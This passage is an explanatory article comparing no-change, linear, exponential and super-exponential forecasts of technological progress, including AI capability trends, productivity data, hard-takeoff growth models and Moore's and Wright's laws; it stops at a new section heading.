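# Extrapolating technological progress: no change, linear trends, exponential growth and hard takeoff

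## Four forecasts from one record of progress

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict how well a technology will perform, what it will cost or how many people will use it. A common method is extrapolation, which means finding a pattern in past measurements and extending it into the future. The best-known pattern is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters extrapolate the computing power used to train new models, the models' scores on standard tests and the length of the tasks they can complete.

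A forecaster looking at a record of progress may expect the present level to persist, the latest gain to repeat, the percentage growth rate to hold, or the growth rate itself to rise. For AI, the most extreme forecast of the last kind is a hard takeoff, a very fast and abrupt rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it, in some versions within days or months. The record alone doesn't determine which pattern to extend, so forecasts from the same data for a date a few years off can differ by orders of magnitude. Much of the disagreement concerns what forecasters know, or think they know, besides the data.

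### Amounts, percentages and doublings

Suppose a measure of some technology is 1 in year 0, 2 in year 1 and 4 in year 2, and a forecaster wants to predict its value in year 5.

The no-change forecast, also called persistence, is the latest value, 4. In *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, Steinhardt calls a similar method, averaging the last few cases, a zeroth-order approximation because it treats the world as roughly constant. Averaging suits a quantity that fluctuates around a level, but the latest value is a better forecast for a rising series. In this example, the average is 2.3, which the measure has already passed.

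A linear trend grows by the same amount each period. The measure gained 2 between years 1 and 2, so a straight line through those two points adds 2 a year and reaches 10 in year 5.

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in each period. The measure grew by 100% in each of the two years on record, and if it keeps doing so it will reach 8 in year 3, 16 in year 4 and 32 in year 5. Under exponential growth the doubling time is constant. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about ten years at 7% growth and exactly one year at 100%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses an estimate that AI capabilities doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is equivalent to multiplying by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year.

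The same paper observes that people tend to expect change to follow a straight line. In the example, this makes little difference at first, since the linear trend gives 6 for year 3 and constant doubling gives 8. By year 12, the linear trend gives 24 and constant doubling gives 4,096.

Growth is also faster when several factors multiply one another. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power per dollar increases by a factor of about 1.5 each year, investment in hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these give a factor of 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". At that rate, effective compute doubles about every 3.6 months, while computing power per dollar alone would take about 20 months to double.

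These patterns are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, a linear trend gradually flattens, and growth with a rising percentage rate curves upwards. A linear forecast of the logarithm is therefore an exponential forecast of the quantity. In the example, the base-2 logarithms are 0, 1 and 2, and a straight line through them reaches 5 in year 5, which gives a forecast of 2^5, or 32. Steinhardt illustrates the difference with Covid cases in the United Kingdom in early 2020. A line fitted to the case numbers for 15 to 25 February rose by about 0.002 cases per million people each day. A line fitted to the logarithm predicted many more cases between the end of February and the middle of March, and was much closer to the actual numbers.

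The remaining forecast is super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time. Suppose that from year 2 onwards each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The measure reaches 8 after half a year, 16 after another quarter and 32 after another eighth. These intervals, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., add up to one year, so the measure passes every finite value before year 3.

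### The growth-law family

All four forecasts are cases of a single equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies as a standard form in economists' models of growth:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant that scales that speed, and p, the growth exponent, determines how strongly the speed depends on the current level. If k is 0, nothing changes. If p is 0, the speed doesn't depend on the level, and growth is linear. If p is 1, the speed is proportional to the level, and growth is exponential. If p is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. For example, at p = 1/2, A rises with the square of time.

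When p is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1), which now rises with A. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. In the example, doubling times halve, which corresponds to p = 2. With k = 1/4 and a level of 4 in year 2, the solution is A = 4/(3 − t), where t is the year. The denominator reaches zero at t = 3, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

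The date of the singularity depends heavily on p. If each doubling took 90% as long as the one before, instead of 50%, p would be about 1.15, the measure would be about 58 in year 5, and the singularity would move from year 3 to year 11. At p = 1, there is no singularity. Super-exponential forecasts therefore vary widely, and some are hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth for several years.

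An infinite value is impossible for most physical quantities, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects one. The usual claim is that a hyperbola may describe a substantial stretch of growth before limits take over, just as an exponential may describe the early part of an S-curve before it levels off. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg similarly argues that a model with a singularity can fit current or near-future growth accurately and still fail before the singular date. He says the main use of such models is to make modellers state their assumptions explicitly.

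Hyperbolic growth is also distinct from hard takeoff, which means rapid change in calendar time. The exponent describes only the shape of the curve, and a hyperbola can unfold over centuries. Sandberg separates fast from slow versions by whether the change happens on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth.

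### A forecast that departs from the past only after today

In the example, the super-exponential forecast fits the record exactly as well as the exponential one, because both have the measure doubling in each of the first two years. They differ after year 2, when the exponential forecaster expects the doubling time to stay at one year and the super-exponential forecaster expects it to start shrinking.

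A bolder forecaster might hold that p had been 2 all along. The curve would then be 4/(3 − t), which gives the recorded values of 4 in year 2 and 2 in year 1, but 1.33 instead of 1 in year 0. If the measurements are accurate, that mismatch counts against the claim. Real records do sometimes support an acceleration that began long ago. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* used a richer statistical model to refit six trends that Koh and Magee had treated as exponential in 2006, and found shrinking doubling times in all six.

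The record gives no reason to expect the change, so a forecaster who predicts it needs a reason from elsewhere. For AI the usual reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. He argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work "could design even better machines".

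The forecast in which each doubling takes half as long as the last comes from a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. In the model, computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and then AI systems running on those computers take over. The first doubling after that takes two years and makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after it half a year, and the singularity arrives four years after the takeover. The model leaves out the growing amounts of labour and capital that Moore's law has needed, and the minimum time it takes to make and install a new generation of chips.

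Accounts of the feedback differ on how suddenly it begins. *Modelling Continuous Progress* reconstructs the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the intelligence explosion. In this view, progress is exponential until the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches human ability across a very broad range of cognitive tasks, and then AI starts improving itself. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a more gradual start, in which AI does 1% of the work of building new AI, then perhaps 5% or 50%, and finally all of it. A gradual start should shorten doubling times before AI takes over the whole job, so measurements could reveal it, whereas a sudden switch might not show up in the record until it happened.

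### Simplicity and closeness of fit

One way to choose among forecasts is to take the locally simplest fit, meaning the simplest curve that describes the most recent data. The no-change forecast uses only the latest level, and a linear trend adds a yearly gain. Nearly any smooth curve looks flat over a short enough stretch and straight over a slightly longer one, so both forecasts can work well over short horizons even when the true curve is neither flat nor straight. Both become less accurate as the horizon lengthens.

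Statisticians usually measure a curve's simplicity by how few adjustable parameters it has, meaning quantities tuned to match the data. Simplicity trades off against closeness of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* explains that a curve with enough parameters can pass through every data point, but it then overfits, reproducing measurement errors along with the underlying regularity. A rule that always preferred the simplest curve would ignore the data. Formulas such as the Akaike Information Criterion reward fit and subtract a penalty for each parameter, but statisticians disagree about how large the penalty should be.

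In the example, the best-fitting straight line misses the middle point by a third of a unit and gives 8.3 for year 5. A parabola, with three parameters, passes through every point and gives 16. An exponential also passes through every point, needs only two parameters (a starting value and a growth rate), and gives 32. The exponential is the best of the three on these criteria. But its only advantage over the parabola is having one parameter fewer, and with just three data points, that is weak support for a forecast twice as high.

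Which trend is simplest also depends on the scale used for the data. The simplest rising curve is a linear trend on an ordinary scale and an exponential on a logarithmic one. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. Because Elo is a logarithmic measure, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one. The same difficulty applies to AI as a whole. Genewein and colleagues write that exponentially growing compute could produce linear gains in capability if returns diminish, exponential gains if capability rises in proportion, or anything in between. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists the use of observable data as a strength of trend extrapolation, but warns that the relation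 between test scores and general intelligence is unclear.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a deeper version of the problem with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after the date will be blue. The forecasts "doubling every year until year 2 and accelerating afterwards" and "doubling every year until year 2 and constant afterwards" have the same structure as "grue". Each looks arbitrary until someone explains why the trend should change at year 2.

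Some philosophers argue that simplicity alone is not a reason to believe a hypothesis. Elliott Sober argues that appeals to simplicity always depend on local background assumptions about the subject. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, calls considerations of simplicity surrogates for background facts. On this view, we should trust a straight line on a logarithmic chart when we have some reason to think that the process compounds, and the straightness alone adds little support.

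### Data and background knowledge

Probability theory gives this dependence an exact form. Let H be a hypothesis about growth, E the record of measurements and K the background knowledge, meaning everything a forecast relies on besides the data series itself. Bayes's theorem, which 1000-Word Philosophy (2022) introduces for beginners, then reads:

P(H | E, K) = P(E | H, K) × P(H | K) / P(E | K)

The left side is the probability of the hypothesis given the record and the background knowledge. P(H | K) is the prior, the probability the forecaster gave the hypothesis before seeing the record. P(E | H, K) is the likelihood, how probable the record would be if the hypothesis were true. When two hypotheses are compared on the same record, P(E | K) cancels, so the ratio of their final probabilities equals the ratio of their priors multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

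The first comparison is between a linear and an exponential account of the whole record. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best exponential makes the values 1, 2 and 4 about 4,000 times as likely as the best line does. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the factor falls to 1.4, so the record barely favors the exponential. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on background knowledge about the size of the errors.

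The record cannot, however, distinguish steady doubling from doubling that accelerates only after year 2. Both hypotheses make the record equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, however precise the instruments are. A forecaster who began with odds of nine to one for steady doubling still has those odds after seeing the data. Only a different kind of evidence can change them, such as a measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research.

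This calculation can favor simpler equations by giving them higher prior probabilities, as the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's Razor*. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the curve is a line" cannot be more probable than "the curve is a parabola or a line". The growth law raises the same issue because exponential growth requires p to equal exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge case. A forecaster who gives this case a high prior needs a reason to expect p to equal 1, other than the neatness of the result.

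Evidence can also support a hypothesis without making it likely. Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis, relative to background knowledge, confirms it in the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls relevance confirmation. A positive test for a very rare disease raises the probability that the patient has it, but the patient may still probably be healthy. Signs of faster AI progress could likewise raise a very low probability of a hard takeoff and still leave it low.

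Forecasters draw on the record of similar cases, called the outside view, and on a model of how the present case works, called the inside view. In Steinhardt's example, a student adds up the problems in a homework assignment and expects to need seven hours, although the last three assignments took between 12 and 16. The outside view does better there because the past assignments resemble the new one. For a technology that might begin to improve itself, it is less clear which past cases are similar enough.

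The table shows what each hypothesis conditions on, and each row relies on more knowledge than the one above it. A forecaster who ignores a known cause of change discards evidence, but relying on more knowledge gives the forecast more ways to go wrong.

| Hypothesis | Growth law | Value in year 5 | What it conditions on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | k = 0 | 4 | The last value |
| Linear trend | p = 0 | 10 | The last change, added to the last value |
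| Exponential growth | p = 1 | 32 | A long record of steady percentage growth, plus a reason for compounding |
| Super-exponential growth, with hard takeoff as the extreme case | p above 1, perhaps only from some future date | About 58 if each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before; past every finite value before year 3 if each takes half as long | A theory of what produces progress and why its pace should rise |

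## No change and steady change

A forecaster needs very little background knowledge to predict that a quantity will stay the same, or that it will keep rising by the same amount each year. Each of these forecasts has beaten more elaborate methods, though both can look naive for a subject like technology. Forecasters can often recognise in advance the cases where these simple forecasts will fail.

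### The no-change forecast

The terms zeroth-order and first-order forecasting come from a standard approximation in calculus. If f(t) is the value of a quantity today, its value after a further time h is roughly

f(t + h) ≈ f(t) + f′(t)h + ½f″(t)h²

where f′ is the slope and f″ is the curvature, the speed at which the slope itself changes. A zeroth-order forecast keeps only the first term. A first-order forecast keeps the first two, which gives a linear trend. The error from ignoring the slope grows in proportion to the horizon h, and the error from ignoring the curvature grows with its square, so a linear trend can look excellent for a while and then go wrong quickly.

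Steinhardt's averaging method, in *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, averages the last three to five similar cases. For example, a student with a class at 9:10 leaves at 9:04 because the bicycle ride takes six to eight minutes, but arrives at 9:20, as on the last three occasions. The student didn't allow time for tying shoes, finding keys and locking the bicycle. An average of past journeys includes all of these delays, even if the student never thinks of them. The best argument for the method is that past outcomes already include the effects of causes the forecaster doesn't know about.

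Whether to forecast with an average or the latest value depends on how the quantity moves. If it fluctuates independently around a fixed level with standard deviation σ, the average of the last five values has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 1.10σ, compared with 1.41σ for the latest value. If it instead follows a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus a random step of standard deviation σ, the latest value is the best possible forecast. Its error one period ahead is σ, compared with about 1.48σ for the five-value average.

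Steinhardt's test case is the number of people the United States deported each year. It rose from about 189,000 in 2001 to 432,000 in 2013, then fell to 332,000 in 2016. In 2018, under the Trump administration, it was 337,287, within 2% of the 2016 figure, although the change of president suggested a large change. Extending either of the two clear trends in the record gives a less accurate forecast than assuming no change. A straight line fitted to all 16 years gives about 457,000 for 2018, and a line fitted to the last four gives about 241,000.

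Examples like this show why forecasting researchers use the no-change forecast as a benchmark. The size of an error means little by itself, because an error of 5% is impressive for a quantity that often doubles and poor for one that hardly moves. Researchers divide a method's typical error by that of the no-change forecast, and one version of this ratio is called Theil's U. A ratio above 1 means the method's extra assumptions made the forecast worse. The line through the whole record has a ratio of about 24 for deportations in 2018.

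The benchmark is hardest to beat when a quantity has no strong drift, or when large institutions change it slowly. Steinhardt notes that the average of the previous five years gave a good prediction of the share of US government spending that went to social protection in 2015. For a new government statistic, he would ask how much direct power the executive has over it and how much it has fluctuated in the past. The same method would have been riskier for arrests at the US border, which have changed rapidly in the past.

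### Where no change fails

Steinhardt suggests that in February 2020 most people would have agreed that Covid cases would rise. Yet they still expected the world at the end of March to look much as it did in mid-February. Cases were doubling perhaps every 4.5 days, and at that pace they would double ten times in the 45 days from 15 February to 31 March, a roughly thousandfold increase. The number of free intensive-care beds had barely changed by late February, so even extrapolating that number would have missed what was coming. It was better to extrapolate the cases and then work out how that many cases would affect hospitals and daily life.

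Tesla's revenue is the opposite case. It grew by about 50% a year between 2015 and 2020, and at that rate it would exceed half of the US economy by 2035. A forecaster who expects the economy to keep roughly its present structure must reject that projection, and Steinhardt guesses that the forecast of little change is closer to the truth. The two examples differ because Covid cases drove the demand for hospital beds, while the size of the economy limits what one carmaker can sell. A forecaster can't tell from either series alone which quantity controls the other.

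No-change forecasts about artificial intelligence have often concerned which tasks machines can do. In *What artificial intelligence can and can't do now* (Harvard Business School Publishing, 2016), the AI researcher Andrew Ng described systems that learn from many examples to turn an input into an output, such as a photo into a label. His rule of thumb was that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it "either now or in the near future". Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that the article's table of what AI could do contains none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025: answering questions, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics.

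Ng was describing the AI of 2016, so the omissions aren't errors in the article. But they would have misled anyone who used the table to forecast the AI of 2025. That forecaster could have predicted faster, cheaper and more accurate photo tagging and speech recognition and still missed most of what happened.

Erdil finds the same assumption in an economic forecast by Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and automation is worth its cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Savings of about 15% on each task correspond to a productivity gain of 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%. This estimate is reasonable if AI remains a better version of the language models of 2024. But if AI learns to do many tasks it could not do in 2024, the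 20% figure is too low, and so is the final estimate.

Erdil still thinks that, for tasks AI systems can already do at some minimal level, extending past trends often predicts the pace of improvement better than reasoning from first principles. Extrapolation works less well for tasks that current systems can't do at all. Past performance on these tasks is zero, so both the no-change forecast and the linear trend predict that it will stay at zero.

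### A linear trend in productivity

Economists have rarely described technology as improving by a constant amount. Their usual measure of technology is total factor productivity (TFP), which The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes as a multiplier that makes capital and labour more productive. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate how much of economic growth increases in capital and labour explain, and attribute the rest to TFP. In textbook models since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, TFP is assumed to grow by a roughly constant percentage, which means p = 1 in the growth law.

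Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that p = 0 describes the data better. In the simplest test, two hypothetical forecasters in 1983 fit US productivity data from 1947 onwards, one with an exponential and the other with a straight line. Both curves fit the years up to 1983 about equally well, but over the following 36 years the straight line stayed close to actual productivity while the exponential overshot it badly. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, the gain was about 0.0245 each year throughout. That is 2.45% growth at the start but only about 0.9% by 2019, because the level was much higher by then. Economists have puzzled over a slowdown in US productivity growth since the 1970s, but Philippon argues that there was no slowdown, because constant yearly gains should produce a falling percentage.

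Philippon then repeated the exercise as a rolling hindcast, a test in which each forecast uses only data available at the time. For the United States between 1890 and 2019, the exponential model's errors were about a quarter larger than the linear model's at ten years, and more than 40% larger at 20 years. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger on average at ten years, and the linear model did better in every country. The most striking case is Taiwan, where productivity followed a nearly straight line between 1955 and 2017 even though it rose fivefold, a pace that people routinely call exponential.

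The test needs a long wait because a straight line and a slow exponential separate slowly. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) calculate the wait in *Is Growth Additive?*. An exponential that starts at 1 with growth rate g exceeds the matching straight line after t years by e^(gt) − 1 − gt, which is close to (gt)²/2 while gt is small. This gap reaches n times the measurement noise σ after about √(2nσ)/g years. With 2% growth, 1% noise and n = 2, that is ten years. The wait is much shorter for a fast-moving technology. By the same reasoning, if a measure doubles every seven months, the two curves would separate in about six months, even with 10% noise.

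Jones and colleagues also compared the two models with a Bayesian test. They gave the exponential model a prior probability of 90% and updated it according to how well each model had predicted productivity ten years ahead, damping the updates so that a few lucky forecasts couldn't decide the result. The evidence up to 1960 was inconclusive, but by 2022 the probability of the linear model had risen from 10% to nearly 100%. They found that professional economists' ten-year forecasts also fit the linear model, although textbooks assume exponential growth. Ireland was an exception among the countries they studied, and the evidence for China was ambiguous.

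Philippon is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first. It compares only two main candidates, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out growth that curves upward less than an exponential, with an exponent between 0 and 1. The result also depends on how economists define productivity. The US line is straight when TFP includes the effects of a better-educated workforce. When Philippon removed those effects, the yearly gains shrank somewhat over time. Alexey Guzey and colleagues, whom Philippon cites in support of linear growth, argue that nobody should use TFP to measure innovation.

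The most important qualification is Philippon's finding that, over longer periods, the yearly gain in productivity has jumped on rare occasions. In Britain, gains began around 1650 and roughly quadrupled around 1830, though these figures are imprecise because Philippon had to infer productivity from income per person. In the United States, yearly gains more than tripled around 1933, as industry adopted electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale. Over several centuries, productivity has therefore followed a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, which together curve upwards.

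Neither model could have predicted the jumps. Philippon notes that a forecaster using the linear method in 1830 would not have realized until about 1850 that anything had changed. He puts the chance of a jump at between 0.5% and 1% a year. At those rates, the chance of a jump during a 20-year linear forecast is roughly 10% to 18%.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

If some technologies do grow exponentially, forecasters who rely on intuition will probably underestimate their growth. In the best-known experiment on this, published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 without calculating. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value five steps after 148 is about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds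 gave estimates below a tenth of it.

In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar model people in these experiments as multiplying at each step by far too small a factor, rather than simply extending a straight line. If the true factor is e^b, people use αe^(βb), where α is usually close to 1 and β is about 0.2 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs. In the example, with α equal to 1 and β to 0.2, the factor falls from 2.72 to 1.22, and the forecast falls from 22,026 to about 400. A linear trend, adding the last gain of 93 five times, would have given 613, which is closer to the true value.

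More data didn't help people extrapolate exponential growth. In Wagenaar and Timmers, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, 128 psychology students saw three, five or seven points from the same curve. Those who saw three gave answers about three times as high, and so more accurate, than those who saw seven. The psychologists attribute this to people judging growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the points are closer together. Timmers and Wagenaar found that students did much better with series that shrank by a constant percentage, and the best quarter answered correctly.

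*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a study from March 2020 in which people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

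People's estimates also depend on how an expert states the growth rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group learned that cases were growing by 26% a day and another that they were doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct answer to the question that followed was close to a million for both groups, but the median answer was 15,000 in the first and 256,000 in the second. Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In the experiment behind *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of those who had to estimate case numbers expected other people to guess too low, and most participants then guessed too low themselves.

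*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) treats the founding 1975 experiment as a case study in flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the pandemic. The later studies used other questions and participants and found errors in the same direction, so the case for the bias no longer depends on the 1975 results. The bias also seems specific to curves, since the 521 people tested in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) extended straight lines precisely and with little bias.

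These experiments can't support exponential forecasts of technology, though they are sometimes used to argue for them. Wagenaar and Timmers told participants to assume that the growth would continue "uninhibited", but a technology forecaster doesn't know whether it will. Many real processes that begin exponentially do slow down, so a habit of expecting less may serve people well outside the laboratory. The students also had only 20 seconds for each problem, whereas a forecaster with a spreadsheet can compute 2^10 correctly and still be wrong to expect ten doublings. In the productivity data, the experts' exponential model made forecasts that were too high. The experiments do give a good reason to distrust a gut feeling that an exponential forecast is absurdly high, and to express such forecasts as doubling times.

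### Straight lines on different scales

Every claim that progress is linear refers to some scale. The roughly linear rise of chess programs in Elo points, for example, is an exponential rise in their odds of winning. An advantage of R points corresponds to odds of 10^(R/400) to 1, so each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The chance of winning follows a third shape. It can't exceed 100%, so it rises along an S-curve. Leaving draws aside, a program that gains 400 points in each period against the same opponent would progress like this:

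| Rating relative to the opponent | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points below | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Equal | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 points above | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 points above | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games. Someone who read only the last column would see rapid progress followed by stagnation, although the program improved as much in the last period as in the first.

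AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, mostly report results like those in the last column. Scores start near zero, climb quickly and then crowd together near the maximum, often within months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, convert them into something closer to a chess rating. Their model assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

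where C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Apart from α, this is the chess formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, the overlaps let them place all the models and benchmarks on one scale, even where two models had no test in common.

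The fitting procedure used no dates, but when Ho and colleagues plotted the results against time, the best models formed a roughly straight line. Their capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. For comparison, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, two models OpenAI released in 2025, are 0.56 units apart. Extending the line from GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives about 4.4 units in October 2028.

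Few people have a feel for capability units, so Ho and colleagues also converted them into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Capability tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely, so a constant yearly gain in capability multiplies the horizon by a constant factor. That factor is e^(3.69 × 0.55) by their formula, or about 7.6 a year, which means the horizon doubles roughly every four months, though their main text gives about five. The linear forecast of capability is therefore an exponential forecast of time horizons, and it reaches 17 weeks in October 2028.

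The forecast also looks less certain when it is converted from units to time horizons. Over three years, the gap between 0.45 and 0.67 units a year adds up to 0.66 units, little more than one year's progress. In time horizons, that gap is a factor of about 11, and the 95% interval for 2028 runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even that interval assumes the conversion formula holds at horizons far longer than any in the data behind it.

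The trend is linear partly because the inputs grew exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that, within families of similar models, capability rises with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Their central estimate is that ten times as much computing power adds about 0.39 units. Better algorithms add roughly another 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. The linear trend would therefore flatten if the exponential growth in computing power slowed.

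Ho and colleagues call their projection naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Investment in computing could slow down, or AI could begin to speed up AI research. A forecaster using their method in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out soon after. A line with one bend, fitted to the history, rises by 0.35 units a year before about April 2024 and 0.69 after it. The pace appears to have nearly doubled, but the method used to find the bend also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

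The scale gives each model a single number, which hides that Anthropic's Claude models do better at coding and worse at interpreting images than their overall capability suggests. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and few resemble ordinary work. The scale also assumes an S-shaped formula, and a different formula could turn the straight line into a curve.

Some scales are even less well founded. Erdil recounts that in 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. At the pace their answers implied, human-level AI was a century or more away. The calculation assumes that progress is steady and that experts can judge what fraction of the distance has been covered.

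### When each forecast is the right default

A simple case shows when a linear trend predicts better than no change. Suppose a quantity rises by an average of b a year, plus random yearly steps with standard deviation σ. A forecaster who predicts no change falls behind by an average of b a year. A forecaster who estimates b from n years of changes will typically be off by σ/√n a year. The linear trend has the smaller expected squared error, at any horizon, when b is greater than σ/√n.

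Deportations barely pass this test. Between 2001 and 2016 they rose by about 9,500 a year on average, but the yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 33,000, which puts the threshold at roughly 8,500, so the trend held almost no usable information. US productivity passes easily. With the level in 1890 set to 1, Philippon finds gains of 0.057 a year after 1933, and Jones and colleagues put the noise at 0.069. The 36 years of data up to 1983 give a threshold of about 0.012.

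The rule depends on the drift staying constant, which no formula can guarantee. No change is the right default when past movement is mostly noise or the horizon is too short for the drift to matter, provided the forecaster knows of nothing already under way that will change the quantity. Covid did not meet that last condition, because the cause was visible in another series. The average of similar cases is also a sound choice for the cost or duration of a project, where forecasters are most likely to err by overlooking delays.

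In a linear trend, both the yearly gains and the noise should be steady on the chosen scale. In the US data, percentage growth was about three times as volatile before the Second World War as after it, while the fluctuations in absolute gains hardly changed. Like the accuracy of the forecasts, this is a reason to think that productivity grows by steady amounts rather than steady percentages. The series should also be far from any floor or ceiling. Erdil notes that if a good test of remote office work existed, a straight line through AI's scores on it might put mastery decades or centuries away, just because current systems would score so poorly.

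Finally, a linear trend suits a technology whose products do little to speed up its own improvement. Philippon uses the example of a microscope that helps scientists find new molecules, which improve people's health. For growth to compound, the molecules would also have to help build better microscopes, which would reveal more molecules, and so on. Philippon considers computer chips the closest case, with progress "probably better than linear but worse than exponential", and finds it hard to imagine examples elsewhere. Philippon writes that compounding growth in services seems almost impossible "short of a true AI revolution".

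## Exponential trends and what keeps them going

Productivity in whole economies has risen along nearly straight lines, but many individual technologies have become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year for decades. These cost records are the strongest evidence for exponential forecasts, because researchers have used them to test such forecasts against later data. How far a forecaster can trust such a trend depends partly on what has kept it steady.

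### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters now also use the name for any cost that falls exponentially with time:

y = Be^(−mt)

Here y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time in years, B sets the starting level and m is the rate of decline. If m is 0.10, the cost falls by just under 10% a year and halves about every seven years.

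In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a different rule, based on the cost of building airplanes:

y = Bx^(−w)

In Wright's law, x is cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, and each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Time has no direct effect, so costs would stop falling if production stopped, whereas under Moore's law they would keep falling.

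The two laws nevertheless give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows exponentially, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose that x = Ae^(gt), where g is the growth rate of production. Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and substituting this into Moore's law gives

y = BA^(m/g) × x^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g.

The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*), while their production has doubled roughly every three years (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*). Under Wright's law, which ties price to cumulative production, these rates imply that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by about 26%. Under Moore's law, the price falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of production. As long as production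 keeps doubling every three years, both laws fit the price record equally well. If production began to double every 18 months, Wright's law would predict that prices would fall by about 18% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. If yearly production instead stopped growing, prices would fall by about 40% over the next decade under Wright's law and 63% under Moore's.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

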